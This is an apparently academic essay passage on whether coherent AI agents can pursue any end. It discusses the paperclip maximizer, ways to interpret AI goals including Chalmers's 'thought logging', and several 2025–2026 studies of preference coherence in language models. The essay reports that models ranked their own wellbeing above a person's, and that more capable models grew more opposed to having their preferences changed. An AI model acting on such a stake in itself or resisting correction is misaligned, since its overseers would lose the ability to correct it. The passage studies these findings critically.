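If a machine turns everything it can into paperclips, we might first suppose that it wants money and expects to sell them. But it carries on after we prove to it that nobody will ever buy another paperclip. We might then suppose that it wants to help people and thinks they need paperclips. But it carries on even after we show it that people are starving because it has used up all the tractors. We can keep supposing that it has one of these more appealing ends only if we also suppose that it ignores overwhelming evidence about markets or hunger, while learning quickly about anything that affects how many paperclips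 it can make. With each test, we have to attribute more foolish beliefs to the machine to preserve the appealing end, so eventually the most charitable interpretation overall is that it wants paperclips.

Williams's theory could lead to the same conclusion. A machine with one unreasonable end and thousands of sensible beliefs may well be more rational than one with a reasonable end and thousands of foolish beliefs, depending on how much a bad end counts compared with a bad belief. Williams also says applying the theory to aliens would require an account of what is rational for them, so human standards may not be the right ones for a machine. Elliott thinks Lewis would likewise have allowed Martians to have basic desires unlike ours.

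Anscombe's conditions are different, because no amount of evidence can outweigh them. By those conditions, a machine that sees no good in paperclips doesn't want them. But it still plans to produce them, corrects its mistakes and gets around obstacles, and we need some word for the state that guides this behavior. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) suggests that a thermostat may have no desires in the ordinary sense but plausibly has the goal of keeping the room at 70 degrees. If we likewise say that the machine has the goal of making paperclips, Anscombe can be right about the word "want" while the machine remains possible and just as dangerous.

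### Evidence from training and inner workings

We could identify the machine's end with fewer tests if we knew how it worked. Suppose engineers have written a program that predicts how many paperclips each plan would produce and carries out the plan with the highest number. The predicted number then plays the role that, according to common sense, a desire plays. Lewis's interpreter could use this evidence, but Davidson's could use only evidence about behaviour.

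An agent's history matters as well. Lewis's principle of charity allows for how Karl's training may have shaped his basic values, and Lewis's example is whether Karl has learned to like raw eel. If developers have rewarded a system only for making paperclips, it is not so strange to suppose that it wants them. But this history would not be conclusive. If the reward always came when a camera showed paperclips, the system might have learned to want paperclips, pictures of paperclips or the reward itself. To find out, we would have to see what it did when it couldn't have all three, or discover which of them it considers when it plans.

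An agent might even have an end that its behaviour doesn't support. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, argues that what a state represents depends on its usual role in creatures of the same kind. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In other calculators of that model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is stored in a register. The same state means the same thing in the faulty calculator, even if the fault stops it from having its usual effects. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, although nothing he does suggests it. By the same reasoning, a faulty copy of a paperclip maker could want paperclips without ever trying to make one.

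Pautz's review gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose Sally has an inner state that normally occurs when she sees a lion and makes her run away. Just once, a pebble causes it, and it makes her reach for the pebble. If the state's usual role determines what she believes, she secretly believes for a moment that a lion is in front of her, which seems absurd. Pautz raises the case against Williams, but it is also a problem for Lewis. Lewis admitted that it can be unclear which kind an individual belongs to, and that what the individual wants may then be indeterminate. This difficulty would arise for two copies of an AI system if developers had trained one further for a different task.

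In the 2025 paper, Chalmers proposes to interpret AI systems by examining their internal mechanisms as well as their behaviour. Researchers can already tell which concepts are active inside a neural network, but this doesn't reveal what the system believes or wants. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew it was representing an earthquake as happening, we would still have to find out whether it believed this, wanted it, or was only supposing it.

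Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", which means recording a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A reliable log could show that a system had the goal of making paperclips before it had made any. But Chalmers notes that research of this kind has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge, so it is much less useful so far for learning a system's ends.

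## What tests of language models show about coherence and ends

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are convenient for testing coherence because a researcher can give the same model thousands of choices without it remembering the earlier ones. Several groups have done this since 2025. Some also examined what the models prefer and found fairly coherent preferences that few people would endorse.

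### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. In each question, they described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

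They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility through gambles, but Mazeika's team relied on how consistently a model chose. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average, so that

P(x ≻ y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where μ is the average, σ² is the variance, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model picks the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

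These utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas answering by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Mazeika and colleagues also compared each model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes, and found that the gap was smaller in more capable models.

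Fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility a model assigns to N lives shows how it trades lives in one group against lives in another. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians' lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These exchange rates can exaggerate how much a model favours one country. If a is the same for two countries and their values of b differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is e^(0.23/a), which is about 1.3 lives to one if a is 1, but ten to one if a is 0.1. So a model that hardly responds to the number of lives will have an extreme exchange rate even if it only slightly favours one country. Favouring one country at all is still disturbing, and the axioms do not forbid it.

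### Better and worse versions of an outcome

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the models are as coherent as this suggests. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three better and three worse versions of each, for instance by making a recession milder or deeper. After another model checked the order of the versions, 100 sets of seven outcomes remained.

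The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same statement, so a model passed for a given ladder and statement only if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell from one step to the next. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent.

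When the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they chose the one ranked better on the ladder about 97 per cent of the time. The failures are therefore conflicts among each model's own answers, and Ajavi and colleagues did not have to impose their own view of what is better.

But the test is strict. If a fall were equally likely at each of the six steps, and independent of the others, a chance of only about 8 per cent per step would produce the average pass rate. Also, not every fall amounts to a cycle. A model that chooses one version over a statement 70 per cent of the time, and a better version over the same statement 60 per cent of the time, still usually prefers both versions to the statement.

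A model can also pass by not responding to the differences. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but the smallest share of cases with a statistically clear upward trend. Passing this way may be coherent, since a terrible statement should lose to all seven versions, but it is weak evidence that the model has a finely ordered set of values.

The two studies may have found different results because one compares outcomes that are further apart in value. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of kayaks and asteroids will often be far apart, so cycles should be rare. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so small inconsistencies are more likely to show up.

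Ajavi's team found no steady improvement with size. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized Mini did better than the full model. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered usually helped, though not always:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning (%) | Pass rate with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
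| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

### Portfolios and gambles

Tests that use choices about money are narrower but easier to control. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

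All 12 models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Their preferences were nearly always transitive, with scores from 0.857 to 1, where random answers would score about 0.5. They all also passed a test of continuity, which checked whether gradually improving a portfolio took it from worse to better than a fixed alternative.

The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed something that should not matter. Offered two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 models put about 95 per cent or more of their probability on one of the two letters labelling them. This bias is harmless when the options are the same, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for it in their other tests by swapping the labels. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly models favoured one of the original two. This test concerns menus, not the independence axiom.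 Scores on it ranged from 0.122, which corresponds to the odds between the original two changing by a factor of about 15, to 0.920, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. The models often still ranked the original two in the same order.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used their own questionnaires to test language models against all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, scoring each model by the proportion of its decisions that complied. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often, across model families and sizes. The researchers also studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail and found that its choices between a sure sum and a gamble closely followed expected winnings.

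The researchers then induced emotions, either by telling the model to act afraid, angry or sad, or by altering its internal activity. Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, but the model's preferences could change a lot. When told to act afraid, the model almost never gambled. That could be coherent, since an agent that values $5 nearly as much as $100 would also refuse most gambles.

Other results look more like incoherence. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, but Qwen3-4B named selling prices below its buying prices. If the model would buy a mug for $6 and sell it back for $5, a trader could make a dollar on each round. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to name modest selling prices. If so, the model might not keep accepting such trades.

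### What the answers leave open

A question that allows only "A" or "B" cannot reveal that a model has no view. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, and Buchanan and Foster's completeness score measures only whether the model answers with one of the permitted letters. Neither measure shows that the model can compare the options.

Mazeika's team found that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome is listed first, and they interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o did so when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate. These results are good evidence that the habit doesn't simply reflect confusion, but they don't distinguish indifference from having no view about which outcome is better. Offering $3,010 instead of $3,000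 would help to separate the two, because an indifferent model should then choose the money, while a model with no view might still pick "A" in both orders.

Allowing "Indifferent" as an answer does not fully solve the problem. In an example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was given a choice between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. It wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't tell which was better without the interest rate, then answered "Indifferent". That answer seems to reflect a gap in its preferences more than a judgement that the two options are equally good.

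The researchers also decide what the outcomes are. When a model prefers that "you" receive a kayak, it might be interpreting "you" as itself, the user or nobody in particular. GPT-4o ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese above American. This may reflect an assumption that people in poorer countries need more help, though that would not explain its preference for Japanese lives. As in Broome's example of Maurice, we have to know which differences between outcomes matter to the model's choices before we can say what it prefers.

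Mazeika's team found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions or relabelled the options. This shows that the answers don't depend much on how the questions are worded or formatted. But a model could still interpret an outcome differently from the researchers, because it could misread every version in the same way.

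The fitted utilities also don't separate ends from means. In 20 scenarios, Mazeika and colleagues gave models two starting situations, each with some chance of leading to a good or a bad result. Larger models tended to value the starting situations according to their likely results. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers made the links unrealistic, for example by having hard work make promotion less likely. So larger models seem to value some things as means, and a model may assign a high utility to money or power without valuing either as an end.

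A model's stated preferences may not guide its actions. When Mazeika's team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities don't explain the other choices, just under 40 per cent. The fire question is also hypothetical, so it doesn't test what a model does when something is at stake.

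### Giving a model different preferences

The same model can express very different preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. This makes it harder to say which preferences, if any, are the model's own.

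Training can produce a more lasting change. The same researchers simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles from the US census, and trained a smaller Llama model to match the assembly's votes. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it had not seen. Buchanan and Foster trained the same small model towards two chosen attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched both.

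Buchanan and Foster's untrained models already differed in their aversion to risk. They describe the value of a portfolio as V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is its expected return, σ its standard deviation, and β the model's aversion to risk. For Qwen 3 (8B), β is 0.0031, and for Ministral 3 (8B) it is 0.0114. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. The formula gives them values of 4.6 and 7.8 for Qwen, but 3.6 and −3.6 for Ministral, so Qwen should choose the second and Ministral the first. Both models' preferences were highly transitive. This is an example of coherence with different preferences, but a modest one, because the models differ in how they value money under risk, not in whether they want it.

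Developers could also train for coherence directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalties that are zero when a model's answers satisfy a set of axioms and grow as the violations worsen. He does not train a model with them. One penalty is the size of the best Dutch book against a model's stated probabilities. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, someone who bets equally against both is guaranteed to gain five cents for every dollar staked.

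Another penalty uses Afriat's theorem about shoppers. The shopper who bought mostly the more expensive fruit each week could have bought the other week's basket for $8 of her $10. Her choices would be consistent only if we ignored any basket that cost $8 or more, so her efficiency is 0.8 and her penalty is 0.2. A shopper who spent everything on apples every week, or everything on pears, would have no penalty.

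Andrews therefore warns that a coherent model's beliefs and utilities "could be terrible", and that developers would still need other ways to judge and train it. The experiments illustrate this warning, but they don't test the logical claim that coherence is compatible with any end. Even if every coherent model so far had been kind, the relabelling proof would still show that a coherent model could be unkind.

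### Does becoming more coherent change ends?

Experiments could show whether greater coherence tends to push ends in some direction, and Mazeika's team found several trends that might seem relevant. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike. The models also became more averse to gaining power by coercion and more opposed to having their preferences changed.

Capability and coherence rose together in this study, so the trends do not show that coherence caused the changes. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the utilities converge because developers train large models on much the same data. Part of the convergence could also be a measurement effect, because more consistent answers contain less noise and would make models look more alike even if their preferences had not changed. Suppose the true utilities of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. If half the variation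 in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If noise falls to 5 per cent of the variation, the measured correlation will rise to 0.76.

Greater capability didn't improve every kind of coherence. When models chose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later, more capable models' choices were closer to hyperbolic discounting, which can leave an agent open to exploitation.

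The effect of reasoning is more suggestive, because researchers can switch it on and off in the same model. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning increased compliance with the axioms and moved choices towards the highest expected winnings. The axioms do not require an agent to maximize expected winnings, since a cautious agent can satisfy them too. A model that works through a gamble in writing may simply calculate the expected winnings and treat the larger number as the right answer. The reasoning would then change the model's preference without coherence playing any part.

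A better test would train copies of one model to have different ends, then penalize only their incoherence, using something like Andrews's penalties. If coherence pushes ends in a particular direction, the copies' ends should become more alike. If Grace is right that repaired preferences stay close to the originals, a copy trained to favor paperclips should still favor them, but trade them more consistently.
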